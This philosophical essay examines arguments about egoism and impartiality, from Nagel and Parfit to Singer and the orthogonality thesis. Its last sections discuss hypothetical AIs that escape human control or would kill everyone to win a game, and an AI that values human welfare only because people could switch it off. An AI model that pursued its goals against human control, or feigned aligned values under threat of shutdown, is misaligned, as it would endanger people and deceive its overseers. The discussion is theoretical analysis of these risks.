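A year later, in *The Limits of Objectivity*, Nagel (1979) no longer claimed that all reasons have agent-neutral counterparts. He thought that if someone has a bad headache, anyone has a reason to want it to stop. Someone who badly wants to become a first-rate pianist has a reason to practise, but other people have little reason to care whether he does. Nagel's rough explanation was that we don't choose to mind pain, while most ambitions come from choices we have made. Other people can understand the pianist's reasons without sharing them. They do have some reason to care about his frustration, since frustration is unpleasant, and about his freedom to pursue his plans.

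Nagel also changed what he claimed for the argument about pain. He said that someone who thinks pain gives reasons only to the person who has it must believe, when she is in pain, that she has a reason to take an aspirin but that there is no reason for her to have one. He found this very peculiar but not contradictory. He thought that logic alone couldn't settle the matter and that we should accept the most believable view. He imagined a burn patient who understands why his own pain gives him a reason to want a painkiller, but asks how the groans from the next bed could give him any reason to want one for his neighbour. Nagel answered that the neighbour's pain is just as awful.

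An egoist could reply that reasons of this kind are ordinary. Each of two chess players has a reason to try to win, though it may not matter which of them does. Nagel would say that chess players chose to care about winning, whereas nobody has to choose to care about a burn. That difference is real, but it shows only that everyone cares about their *own* burns.

Rachels (2002), in *Nagelian arguments against egoism*, examined several arguments of this sort and thought that all but one failed completely. The remaining argument appeals to introspection: when I am in pain, I seem to have a reason to end it that has nothing to do with its being mine. Rachels thinks this provides some grounds for rejecting egoism. But nobody has ever felt a pain that wasn't their own, so even if a pain's being ours were part of the reason to end it, we might not notice, because we have nothing to compare it to.

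In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel allowed for three kinds of agent-relative reason. Some come from a person's own projects, such as climbing Kilimanjaro, and some from special ties, such as those between parents and children. The third kind limits what we may do to people. Nagel imagines that you have crashed your car on a lonely road and your friends are badly hurt. The only person who could lend you a car has locked herself in the bathroom in terror, leaving her small grandchild with you. Twisting the child's arm might make her tell you where the keys are. The harm to him would be much smaller than the harm to your friends, but you seem to have a strong reason not to be the one who does it. *Going Nowhere* (1990), a discussion of the book, notes that Nagel had not yet found a place for the personal point of view in his earlier work.

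Nagel's later view still implies that Vera would be unreasonable to ignore the cyclist's pain, because he thinks such pain gives everyone a reason. But he no longer says that she would be denying that other people are real.

### Korsgaard on reasons people share

Nagel's later view sorts reasons into those that belong to one person and those that hold from no particular person's point of view. Korsgaard thinks this leaves out the most important kind, those that exist between people.

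Her argument starts from the child whose arm you might twist. If your reason not to do it were agent-relative, it would belong only to you, like a climber's reason to climb Kilimanjaro. A bystander might notice that the climber was ignoring that reason, but the climber could tell him to mind his own business. You could then say the same to the child, which is absurd, because he has every right to complain. So your reason must be partly his.

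Korsgaard thinks such reasons arise when people recognise each other as people. Unlike the sun, they wouldn't exist in a world without people. You can't accept being used like that yourself, so if the child asks how you would like it, you must either stop or give up your own claim against being used, and she thinks nobody can give that up. She says much the same about indifference to someone's suffering, because we resent it when others are indifferent to ours.

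She also gives an account of what "mine" adds to an ambition. Suppose she hopes to write a book about Kant that is good enough to be required reading. She thinks it would be good if someone wrote such a book, and she wants to be the one who does. The personal wish may get her through years of hard work, but it gives her no reason to stop a rival from writing the book first. Similarly, a man may want to be the one who makes his wife happy, but if he tries to prevent anyone else from doing so, something has gone wrong with his love.

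This seems right about ambitions to do something good, but it doesn't fit pain very well. When Vera has toothache, she just wants her own pain to stop. She doesn't first think that someone should be free of toothache and then hope to be that person.

Even if Korsgaard's account is correct, it wouldn't make Vera impartial. Korsgaard thinks that everything good is good *for* someone, and that the sum of two people's happiness isn't good for anybody, so she rejects adding up happiness across people as utilitarians do. Friendship and marriage can create claims that strangers don't share. But someone nearby who needs immediate help does give us a reason to act, and the cyclist is certainly in that position.

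Vera might reply that she makes no claims on anyone, so nobody has a claim on her. Korsgaard answers that having a reason at all means making a claim, on other people or at least on oneself at other times. She concludes that the only possible reasons are ones that people can share.

This depends on what "share" means. Korsgaard points out that a mountaineer can explain why she climbs so that others see the point of it. But someone can understand a reason without having it, as Kalin's chess example showed. Korsgaard also admits that her argument doesn't explain why we must recognise someone else as a person, only what follows if we do.

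### Which one is me

Nagel's original argument assumed that an impersonal description of the scene left nothing out. If that is wrong, T. N. may have learned something when he added "I am T. N.", and a reason may be able to depend on what he learned.

The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, trying to find the shopper with the torn sack and tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap. Finally Perry realised that he was the shopper he was trying to catch, and he stopped and straightened the sack in his own cart.

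In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) argues that no name or description could replace "I" in his new belief, "I am making a mess." He had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. Believing that John Perry was making a mess would have made him look in his own cart only if he also believed that he *was* John Perry. Longer descriptions have the same problem. He might have thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi, but he would still have needed to believe that he was that philosopher. And if he had shaved that morning and gone to a different supermarket, this description wouldn't have fitted him, though he would still have been right that he was making a mess.

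Self-locating beliefs are beliefs about who, where or when one is. Two lost campers can agree with every sentence in their guidebook and still disagree about which lake they are beside. A professor can believe all morning that the department meeting starts at noon, and get up only when he realises that it is noon *now*.

Some philosophers say that these cases aren't special, because people often know something under one description and not under another. Lois Lane, for example, knows that Superman can fly, but not that Clark Kent can. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that the cases are special, at least in the sense he originally meant.

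David Lewis made the case harder to dismiss by removing this sort of ignorance. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), he imagined a world with two gods. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each knows every objective truth about their world, including every true description of both gods, but neither knows which of the two he is.

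Lewis concluded that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself, and that what we believe isn't always a proposition about what the world is like. A god could know every true proposition about the world and still not know where in it he lives. When he discovers that he lives on the tallest mountain, he ascribes that property to himself.

These examples count against the idea that a rational person can't treat her own interests as special because an objective picture of the world leaves out which person she is. Someone who follows the evidence will also have beliefs about who she is. If Perry had kept walking after the evidence pointed to his own cart, he would have reasoned worse without being any more objective. Only a description from no one's position leaves out the first person, and epistemic rationality doesn't require anyone to limit her beliefs to that description.

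It doesn't follow that self-locating beliefs support selfishness. Perry may have straightened the sack because he thought that *any* shopper with a torn sack should stop making a mess. Even a perfectly impartial shopper would need to know which cart was hers. So these cases show that everyone needs self-locating beliefs to act, but not that "it is mine" is a reason.

Nagel had noticed the puzzle himself. In his 1979 lectures, he said it seemed there must be a fact that he was Thomas Nagel, yet an impersonal description of the world had no place for it. He proposed that each of us contains an "objective self", which can form a picture of the world from no particular point of view. To think "I am Thomas Nagel" is to recognise that this self also sees the world through Thomas Nagel's eyes. He thought this required no irreducible first-person fact. But Lewis's gods each have a perfect picture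 of this kind, and neither can tell through whose eyes he is seeing. So the puzzle seems to remain, as a question about whose eyes the objective self sees through.

### Thomas's omniscient observer

William Thomas thinks that Nagel gave up too easily. He says that, as far as he can tell, nobody has seriously tried to revisit the argument since Sturgeon's criticism. Powell, at least, has revisited it. *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism* restates the argument and concludes that any argument of its kind must fail.

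Thomas avoids Nagel's claims about motivation, which were Sturgeon's main target, and argues from what a person learns by finding out who she is:

1. Imagine an impersonal observer who knows every fact, including what each person's experience is like. The observer knows that A has a sense of being A, that B has a sense of being B, and that both are equally real.
2. If this observer controlled everyone's actions, it would have no reason to make A favour A's interests over B's.
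3. Now imagine jumping from the observer's position into A's mind. You may think you have learned that you are A, and that A's happiness is therefore yours.
4. But the observer already knew that A has the experience of being A, so you have learned nothing.
5. So "I am A" can't provide a reason that wasn't there before. To treat it as one is to treat other people's sense of self as less real than your own.

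The observer knows everything Pearce thought a complete grasp of the world should include, so Vera can't object that it leaves out how anything feels. Thomas allows that we need self-locating information to know what we can *do*. If you find that you can wiggle A's toes, for example, you know whose actions you control. But he claims that this information doesn't affect which of those actions we have reason to choose.

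We can test this with Lewis's gods. Suppose both have the same toothache, and there is one dose of painkiller. A messenger asks one of them, without telling him which god he is, whether to send it to the tallest mountain or the coldest. The god's options are the same whichever god he is. He then learns that he lives on the tallest mountain. An impartial god still doesn't mind where the dose goes, but a selfish god will have it sent to the tallest mountain.

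On Thomas's account, the god has learned nothing, since he already knew that the god on the tallest mountain feels like that god. That is very hard to believe, because he now knows whether sending the dose there would stop his own toothache, and a moment ago he didn't.

Thomas thinks it *seems* that we learn something because, without realizing it, we imagine a self that travels from the observer into A's mind, and we take "I am A" to mean that this self landed in A. No such self exists, and A was A all along. This may be right about his own example, but it doesn't apply to the gods, because neither of them has travelled anywhere. Each has always lived on his own mountain and didn't know which one it was.

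Thomas's observer may not be omniscient, either. In *De Se Knowledge and the Possibility of an Omniscient Being*, Torre discusses Patrick Grim's argument that no being could know everything, because nobody else can know what I know when I know something about myself in this way. Torre replies that on Lewis's theory there are two senses in which someone else can know it, and that one of them leaves room for an omniscient being. Thomas's observer might therefore still count as omniscient, but the gods already know every objective fact and still have something to learn.

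Thomas's argument is stronger if he accepts that the god learns something but denies that this information is a reason. An impartial god would learn the same thing and still be indifferent about the dose. Not every piece of self-locating information is a sensible basis for caring about things. The man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays needs to know what day it is to plan his operations, but his preference is still strange.

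But the observer's neutrality can't show that "it is mine" is equally irrelevant. Egoists say that A has a special reason to promote A's happiness because it is A's own. The observer is neither A nor B, so egoists and impartialists alike would expect it to have no reason to favour either of them.

The argument also would not give Vera a reason to help anyone. Thomas says that the observer treats people equally only because it has no reason to do otherwise. It has not adopted a principle that decisions should promote people's interests. If Vera may use only the reasons the observer has, she could lose her reason to avoid breaking her own leg without gaining a reason to phone about the cyclist's leg.

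### Caspar Hare on the presence of one's own experiences

A defender of self-concern could look for a deeper fact than "I am the god on the tallest mountain". Caspar Hare, whose morphing argument supports impartiality, proposed one in his 2009 book *On Myself, and Other, Less Important Subjects*. He suggested that one's own experiences are *present* in a way that nobody else's are. If Vera broke her leg, her pain would be present. The cyclist feels real pain, but it isn't present in that way. On this view, Vera can say that her pain matters more because it is worse for a pain to be present, not just because the pain is hers.

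Hare accepts that other people have experiences, so he is not a solipsist in the usual sense. He also accepts that, from the cyclist's point of view, the cyclist's pain is present and Vera's isn't. This makes his view less extreme, but it also obscures what advantage Vera has. If each of them is right from their own point of view, special presence looks a lot like what Lewis's god learned when he found out where he lived, and we still have to ask whether it is a reason. If Vera is right absolutely and the cyclist is wrong, Hare's view seems much closer to solipsism than he wants it to be.

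The view also leaves open how much an experience should count when it isn't present. Even if Vera's experiences have a special quality that the cyclist's lack, relieving his agony could still be worth a minute of her time.

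## Whether concern for one's own future supports concern for others

Vera pays into a pension every month to provide for herself at seventy. Rational egoists would approve, since they think it is irrational to ignore a pain because it comes later. They also think it is rational to ignore a pain because it is someone else's. Yet Vera can no more feel the pains of her old age today than she can feel a cyclist's broken leg. If she should care about her own future pain, why may she ignore the cyclist's?

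Sidgwick thought that if a utilitarian must explain why anyone should give up her own happiness for someone else's, an egoist must explain why anyone should give up a pleasure now for a greater one later. Nagel built on this comparison. *Nagel's Internalism* explains that he expected reasons for altruism to have the same form as reasons for prudence, so he dealt with prudence first. He thought that a person who ignores her future fails to see the present as one time among others, much as an egoist fails to see herself as one person among others.

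### Robbing one's own pension fund

Pearce used the same comparison in the 2013 debate about Jane and her hamburger. If Jane keeps drinking with her friends even though tomorrow she will badly want not to have a hangover, she gives in to the weaker preference because it is more vivid. Pearce thought she does the same when she puts her wish for a burger before the cow's wish to live. When another commenter said that favouring oneself might make someone a bastard but not irrational, Pearce asked whether a person who steals from their own pension fund is an even bigger bastard, or irrational.

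Most people would call it irrational to rob a fund meant for one's own future, and they then have to explain why robbing somebody else's fund isn't also irrational. A strict follower of Hume can avoid the problem, because Hume didn't think it unreasonable to prefer one's own lesser good to one's greater good. An egoist has much more difficulty with the question.

A third participant answered that the choice of word depends on where we draw the boundaries of an agent. Raiding one's own pension would be theft if each moment of a life were a separate agent, and raiding anybody's would be merely stupid if all sentient beings were one agent. He thought we have good reason to draw the boundaries around persons, because persons can make enforceable contracts, and agents who can do that tend to outcompete those who can't. This may well explain why we talk as we do, but it concerns which agents succeed,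 and Pearce was asking whose interests a perfectly rational agent would take into account.

Suppose that raiding a fund would bring Vera 2 units of welfare now and cost its owner 10 in thirty years' time, and that nobody would ever catch her. Her decision depends on the weight she gives to the loss:

| View | Weight of her own later loss | Weight of a stranger's loss | Raid her own fund? | Raid the stranger's? |
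|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | 1 | 1 | No | No |
| Rational egoism | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Only her present feelings count | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

Only the egoist treats the two losses differently.

### Parfit's attack from two sides

Parfit thought that this made egoism unstable. Egoism is neutral about times but relative about persons, so defenders of impartial morality and defenders of what he called the Present-aim Theory can both attack it. On the Present-aim Theory, a person has most reason to do whatever best serves the aims she has *now*, provided that those aims aren't irrational. Her present aims can include her grandchildren's happiness or a comfortable old age, so this theory is very different from the view in the bottom row of the table, which Parfit considered absurd.

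His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A defender of impartiality says that, seen as part of the whole, Vera's good is no more important than anyone else's.
2. The egoist replies that Vera isn't the whole. She is asking what *she* should do, so she may answer from her own point of view.
3. But Vera is always asking what she should do *now*. By the same reasoning, she may answer from her present point of view.
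4. So if a reason can belong to one person and nobody else, it can also belong to her at one time and not at others.
5. So the egoist can't insist that Vera must give her later interests the same weight as her present ones.

The egoist could reject the fourth step and argue that reasons hold equally at all times. But any argument she gives for this may also show that reasons hold equally for all people, which would commit her to impartiality.

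Parfit also doubted that egoists are really neutral about time. He imagined that for fifty years he had wanted above all to help save Venice, and had paid regularly into a fund for it, but then stopped caring about the city. If his good consists in fulfilling all his desires, whenever he has them, he may have to keep paying for the sake of a desire he no longer has. An egoist who finds that silly has to explain why past desires don't count. If she says that it is because they are past, she has admitted that time can matter. (An egoist who cares only about pleasure and pain doesn't have this problem, because nobody can improve an experience that is over.)

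Even if the comparison is sound, and Vera should treat distance in time and distance between people alike, she still has to decide how much weight to give each loss. She could raise the weight of the stranger's loss to 1, as Nagel hoped, lower the weight of her own later loss to 0, or set both at a half. To choose, she needs to know whether the case for prudence is better than the case for favouring herself, and she can't learn that from the comparison.

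The Present-aim Theory would also leave her life much as it was. She now cares about her old age, so she has a reason to save for it. She doesn't care about the cyclist, so she can rationally walk past him unless her indifference is itself irrational.

### Brink on compensation

Parfit admitted that the resemblance between "I" and "now" is only formal, since times aren't much like people. An egoist can therefore look for a difference between times and people that justifies treating them differently. David Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, argues that compensation is one. If Vera goes without a holiday to pay into her pension, she later benefits from her own sacrifice. If she gives up a minute for the cyclist, he gets the benefit, and nothing makes up for her loss unless he does something for her in return.

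The idea comes from a familiar objection to utilitarianism. John Rawls and Robert Nozick argued that utilitarians treat society as if it were one person, who can sensibly suffer in one part of life to gain in another. Nozick pointed out that someone we sacrifice for others gets nothing back and has only one life.

A critic could say the same about the parts of a single life. Vera at forty goes without the holiday, and Vera at seventy gets the money, so Vera at forty never gets anything back. Brink has several answers:

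- If we divide a life into parts, it is hard to know where to stop. A momentary part doesn't last long enough to receive any compensation.
- Longer parts overlap. This afternoon belongs to Vera's forties, to her career and to her years in her present house, so there is no definite answer to which part made the sacrifice.
- The parts of a life share a body and have to cooperate on anything that takes time. Brink compares them to the strands of a rope. We can pick out a strand, but the rope is the more obvious thing to talk about.
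- It doesn't matter that most of Vera's life is absent when she decides. A government can act for a whole nation although most of its people take no part, and in the same way Vera can act today on behalf of her whole life.

These are good reasons to count gains and losses by whole persons, and they answer the charge that the egoist draws her line at random. But they support egoism only if a sacrifice must be compensated to be rational, which defenders of impartiality deny. Nozick was objecting to forcing people to make sacrifices for others. Someone can agree with him and still think Vera has an excellent reason to give up a minute voluntarily. A present-aim theorist might also ask why compensation in thirty years should move Vera today if she doesn't care about it.

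### What happens if a person divides

Brink's answer depends on the unity of a person's life, which Parfit thought we greatly exaggerate. In his view, a person's survival over time consists only in the physical continuity of the brain and body and in overlapping chains of psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and traits of character. He thought there was no further fact about whether the person survives. He compared people to nations and clubs. If a political party splits in two, we can know everything that happened without knowing whether either half is "really" the old party.

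Most people feel that their own case must be different. Parfit tried to shake this conviction by imagining that surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body. Both people wake up with his character and seem to remember his life. (The case is less far-fetched than it sounds. Some real patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons had disconnected seem to have had two separate streams of consciousness.) There are three things he might say:

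- He is one of the two people. But they are exactly alike, so nothing could make him this one and not the other.
- He is both of them. But they are two different people, who might go on to live on different continents.
- He is neither of them. Parfit thought this was the best description, but it doesn't follow that the operation is as bad as death, because his relation to each person contains everything that ordinary survival needs. As he put it, "Two does not equal zero."

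Derek Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, rather than being the same person. These relations usually go with being the same person, but they needn't.

Parfit found this liberating. He wrote that his life had once seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and that the glass walls disappeared when he changed his mind. He said he now cared less about the rest of his own life and more about the lives of others.

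Vera's concern for the woman she will be at seventy might weaken if her tie to that woman consists of memories, plans and traits. Such a tie comes in degrees and will probably be weak in thirty years, whereas the egoist treats it as complete and the boundary between Vera and the cyclist as deep. Some philosophers go further and say that, if Parfit is right about persons, nobody has any special reason to care about her own future. John Perry once argued that a person's reason to prevent her own future pain is the same as her reason to prevent a stranger's, unless the pain would interfere with her present projects.

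But the two changes Parfit noticed in himself are separate. Losing her special reason to care about the woman of seventy wouldn't give Vera a reason to care about the cyclist. Perry's view makes her impartial only because he assumes she already has some reason to prevent a stranger's pain. Without that assumption, she might simply stop caring about either of them.

### Caring about the connected series

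An egoist can also accept Parfit's account of persons and remain an egoist. She can say she never cared about a further fact. She cares about whoever will be connected to her by memory, intention and character, and the cyclist won't be. Parfit thought this position was defensible, as was the view that we have no special reason to be concerned about our own futures. He knew of no argument that refuted either.

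Parfit considered it a bad defence of the egoist to argue that people have good reason to care specially about their children, who are not identical to them, because a sceptic can ask why that concern is justified too. He added that we don't *anticipate* a child's pain as we do our own, and that perhaps only the missing further fact could have justified such anticipation.

He thought he had a better argument against the egoist's demand for equal concern about all parts of one's future. If connectedness is part of what justifies self-concern, Vera may reasonably care less about times when she will be less connected to her present self. Her reason would be the weaker connection, not the distance in time itself, and it would make little difference over a month but might make a lot over forty years.

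Parfit's example is a boy who starts to smoke, knowing but hardly caring that it may kill him painfully fifty years later. If the boy is allowed to discount his distant future, we can't always call him irrational. Parfit suggested we should call him immoral instead, because we shouldn't do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to other people. By this standard, someone who raids her own pension fund may be doing wrong without being irrational, so Parfit might well answer Pearce's question with "a bastard". Pearce wrote of Jane's "namesake and successor", and thought Jane would be less biased if she took a thoroughly Parfitian view of identity.

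Brink rejects the discount. He points out that an addict who gives up drugs, or a neo-Nazi who learns tolerance, may change a great deal, and that on Parfit's view they would have less reason to make the change because the improved person would be less connected to them. Parfit's partial answer was that the value of a future person to us depends on that person's qualities as well as on our connection to them. He would gladly have lost his own laziness and fear of flying, for example. Brink adds that change needn't reduce connectedness if people bring it about themselves by thinking about how they want to live.

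Brink also argues that a person's identity depends on continuity, which can run through many links without weakening, and that all parts of a life are equally parts of it. Parfit could accept both claims. He observed that all his relatives are equally his relatives, but he could still leave more to his children than to his cousins. Brink replies that we should instead imagine sharing out property that belongs to the whole family, in which case equal shares seem fair. This reply is persuasive if the whole person is the one deciding, as Brink believes. If Vera as she is today is the one deciding, the money looks more like hers to leave as she likes.

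Even if Parfit is right about this, it gives Vera little reason to care about the cyclist's welfare. Suppose she gives her own welfare at seventy a weight of 0.6 because she will have changed so much by then. The cyclist shares none of her memories or plans, so the same rule gives her no reason to raise the weight of his welfare above 0.

### The fears of Buddhist monastics

Many Buddhist philosophers, such as Śāntideva, taught that people who realize they have no lasting self will become less afraid of death and more generous. Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) tested this prediction in *Death and the Self*. They surveyed Tibetan monastics in India who had studied the doctrine for years, and compared them with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Christian and nonreligious Americans. They also asked 30 Buddhist scholars how a good Buddhist should answer.

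The surveys covered three main things, and many people answered more than one of them:

- *The self.* In a group of 520 people, participants rated how connected they would be to themselves in a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same).
- *Death.* A larger group of 1,585 people, including 300 monastics, rated how far various thoughts about dying frightened them. Four of the items concerned the destruction of the self, and the researchers scored these from 1 to 7.
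- *Giving up life.* A group of 1,181 people, including 240 monastics, imagined having six months to live and a single dose of medicine that would give them six more. If they didn't take it, it would go to a stranger with the same disease. They chose ten times, as the stranger's gain rose from a month or less to more than five years.

| Group | Connection to future self (0–100) | Fear of losing the self (1–7) | Never gave up the medicine |
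|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.04 | Not asked |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 3.63 | Not asked |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| Christian Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 3.11 | 25.7% |
| Nonreligious Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 3.33 | 31.2% |

The monastics denied the lasting self more firmly than anyone else. Every one of them rated their connection to their future self in five years at zero, and 95 percent said they used the doctrine to cope with the thought of death. Yet they were by far the most afraid of losing the self, though the scholars thought a good Buddhist should score only 2.23 on that fear. Their overall fear of death was no higher than in most of the other groups, which isn't clear from the paper's abstract. They were also the least willing to give up the medicine. Someone who won't give up six months so that a stranger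 can have more than five years is giving the stranger's time less than a tenth of the weight of her own.

This result counts against the idea that people who come to deny the self will automatically care less about themselves. But it doesn't show that the doctrine made the monastics more selfish, because they chose monastic life and differ from the other groups in many ways besides their beliefs about the self. The choices were also hypothetical. Some monastics may have thought that their lives did more good than a stranger's. Even an impartial person might keep the medicine for that reason, although each month of their life would have to do over ten times as much good as a month of the stranger's.

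Nichols and colleagues suspect that the monastics believed the doctrine without fully absorbing it. Remembering a first kiss makes it seem that the kiss happened to *me*, whatever I believe about selves. When the Tibetan saint Milarepa describes in his autobiography how he found his mother's bones in the ruins of their home, he sounds as though he is remembering something that happened to him, rather than to an earlier bundle of traits. The researchers also suggest that the doctrine may remove the comforting belief in a self that passes on to the next life, but not the sense of being the same person throughout this one. Death would then seem to end the only self the monastics really believed in.

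Buddhists draw a similar distinction. They think argument can remove a philosophical belief in the self, but only long meditation can remove the instinctive one. None of the participants were long-term meditators, so the study tested the effects of doctrine, not meditation. It also covered only the Tibetan tradition. Garfield, Nichols and colleagues' *Ego, Egoism and the Impact of Religion on Ethical Experience*, a companion paper by the same four researchers, reports that the effects of a Buddhist upbringing are often significant but not always as expected. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the results about death and the medicine.

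A replication would show more about what moves people, but not about what they have reason to do. Parfit expected always to have some doubts about his own view, and compared them to the fear he felt when looking down from a window at the top of a skyscraper, although he knew he was safe. His fear was no evidence that the window was dangerous, and the monastics' fear is likewise no evidence that they have lasting selves. Their choices don't show that they had good reason to keep the medicine. Even if they had all given it away, Vera could still have asked why she should do the same.

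## Whether better reasoners become more impartial

Even if Vera can agree that the cyclist's pain matters and still keep walking, she may be unusual. Perhaps people who reason well usually come to care about strangers, whether or not logic requires it. That is a claim about what reasoning causes, separate from the claim that reason requires impartiality.

Whether better reasoners become more impartial can bear on whether rationality requires impartiality. As children get better at arithmetic, more of them agree that 7 + 5 = 12, and the best explanation is that it's true and they can now see it. Similarly, if good reasoners from very different backgrounds all became impartial, that would be some evidence that they had recognized a reason to be. But an education that sharpens people's reasoning may also give them foreign friends or teachers with strong opinions, and these could explain the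 change instead. If good reasoners stayed selfish, that wouldn't prove much either, because people can understand a reason without acting on it, as when someone understands compound interest perfectly but never saves.

### Singer's escalator

Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*, compared reasoning to an escalator. We may step on meaning to go only a few metres, and then find it hard to avoid going all the way to the top. The ride goes roughly like this:

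1. People who live in groups have to justify their conduct to one another. "It benefits me" persuades nobody else, so they learn to give reasons that don't depend on who is speaking.
2. "It benefits my village" fails for the same reason.
3. So does "it benefits my country". Someone who rejects the first two answers can't consistently accept this one.
4. Species is no better a stopping place, so concern should extend to every being that can feel pleasure or pain.

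Singer expected the standards of rational, social beings to tend towards impartiality, even in a remote galaxy, though he allowed that other forces might hold back this tendency. One of his examples is a French law under which the state confiscated a foreigner's property when he died. The revolutionaries abolished it in 1790 in the name of human brotherhood. Napoleon's code then limited the exemption to foreigners whose own countries treated French citizens the same way, and France dropped that restriction in 1819.

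History of this kind has other possible explanations. Edward Westermarck, writing early in the twentieth century, thought that sympathy had widened because communities had grown from villages into nations. Singer accepted that reasoning and the growth of communities had probably both played a part, which makes it hard to tell how much reasoning contributed.

Singer's prediction is also more about public standards than about individuals, so it allows for someone like Vera. He pointed out that 94 percent of people in Britain didn't give blood, and that many of them surely reasoned as well as the donors. He thought people dislike inconsistency between what they defend in public and what they do, but that older desires to look after themselves and their families are often stronger. Someone could even argue impartially in public and pursue her own interests in private without inconsistency, if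 self-interest was her overriding principle all along.

In an afterword to the 2011 edition, he withdrew part of his argument. He had treated equal consideration of interests as the position people are left with once they stop believing in objective values. He now thought that "my interests are one set among many" describes the world, while "my interests are no more important than anyone else's" is a claim about value and needs its own defence. The prediction could still be true, but it is less clear that reasoning alone would lead anyone from the description to the claim about value.

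In 2013 Pearce observed that science had exposed many biases that once helped our ancestors survive, and he expected a superintelligence to take up every first-person perspective, weigh them all impartially and act accordingly. He called his assumptions contestable and admitted that seeing more perspectives doesn't guarantee acting on them. Another participant in the discussion suspected that minds which favoured themselves would gather resources more effectively and might therefore prevail, regardless of what impartial minds understood.

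### The orthogonality thesis

The main rival to these predictions is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The name comes from the axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis doesn't limit its position on the other. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at finding means to ends. The words "more or less" allow for odd exceptions, such as a superintelligence whose goal is to be stupid.

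The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people defend this claim but then rely on a stronger one about which minds are likely. A mathematical genius who hates mathematics is possible, for example, but we wouldn't expect to meet many. If Clippy is possible, reason doesn't have to lead to impartiality, but Singer could still be right that it tends to.

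Pearce accepted a similar division. He doubted that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer was feasible, but said that if one was feasible, the thesis was most likely true. He limited his prediction to minds that feel pleasure and pain.

### Müller and Cannon on reflecting about goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the orthogonality thesis holds only for a narrow kind of intelligence. They criticise the argument that a superintelligent AI might destroy humanity because it could have any goal. They say an AI would need *general* intelligence to escape human control, and that this covers nearly everything human minds can do, including reflecting on their goals. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may realise that winning isn't the point and let the child win.

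They imagine a program whose goal is to win at Go, and which is clever enough to consider robbing a bank to bribe its opponent or killing everyone to improve its chances. They ask what would stop a program that can think that far beyond the game from realising that some things are more important than winning at Go.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider the thought that something is more important than winning, but might reject it. Greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "more important" means more important by the program's own goal, then nothing is more important than winning, and a very intelligent program would know that.

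Reflection wouldn't usually change its goal either, since, like Clippy, it would judge any new goal by the one it already had. Häggström allows for exceptions. Suppose a stronger AI that wants to protect ecosystems orders Clippy to adopt the same goal. It threatens to destroy Clippy and every paperclip it finds if Clippy refuses, and offers to build and maintain a heap of 100,000 trillion paperclips if Clippy obeys. Clippy then gives up its original goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

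Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop this idea in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. If people would switch off an AI that didn't value their welfare, and could tell whether it really did, the AI might come to value it. Competition among many equally powerful AIs might also push them all towards nearly the same goals. Miller et al. conclude that the orthogonality thesis is false if it means that any mind could keep any goal in any environment, but not if it means only that each combination of mind and goal is possible in some environment.

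So intelligence could lead a selfish mind to give weight to others, but only to those who could help or threaten it. This would exclude a man with a broken leg on an empty road, who can do neither.

### What would have to be true

Häggström saw a weakness in his own reply, which assumes that a very intelligent mind can keep a goal like Clippy's. He thinks this would be false if three things were true together:

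- There is an objectively true morality.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what it is.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what it is will act on it.

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out, since philosophers dispute all three claims. A prediction of impartiality needs a fourth claim, that the true morality is impartial. If it instead required everyone to put their own family first, then under the other three claims the most intelligent minds would converge on favouring their families.

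Müller and Cannon could answer that we needn't settle any of this, because people do reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. That is true, but people, unlike Clippy, have many goals and can judge one in light of another, as the adult at the chessboard did.

Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with a middle position, that reflective minds might settle on one of several stable sets of goals, depending on where they started. Someone who began with a little sympathy for strangers might end up impartial, while an AI that began by valuing only paperclips might go on making them.

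### Values learned along with facts

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) denies that intelligence and values are separate in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. By training on human writing, these models learn which answers people find plausible, and a plausible answer usually has to be both correct and decent. If asked to design a system for making as many paperclips as possible, such a model might propose new materials, but Heylighen puts the chance that it would propose human flesh at zero.

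He also argues more generally that a mind that tested every possible step against a single goal would face far too many options. Its list of obstacles to paperclip production would include termites, sunspots and nesting birds, and each remedy would create new problems, just as replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but brings rust. People cope with this, he says, because a great variety of inherited and learned values rules out most options before deliberation starts.

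The point about language models concerns how one kind of mind gets its values, so it doesn't show that other kinds of mind are impossible. The general argument would show that if it worked, but Clippy wouldn't have to list every obstacle. A chess program that aims only to win can learn to ignore most legal moves, and Clippy could learn similar shortcuts.

Even if Heylighen is right, he gives us no reason to expect impartiality. People write about fairness, but also about patriotism, revenge and love for their own children. A model that absorbed all of this would have values much like ours, and most of us care more about some people than others.

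### Reflective thinking and concern for strangers

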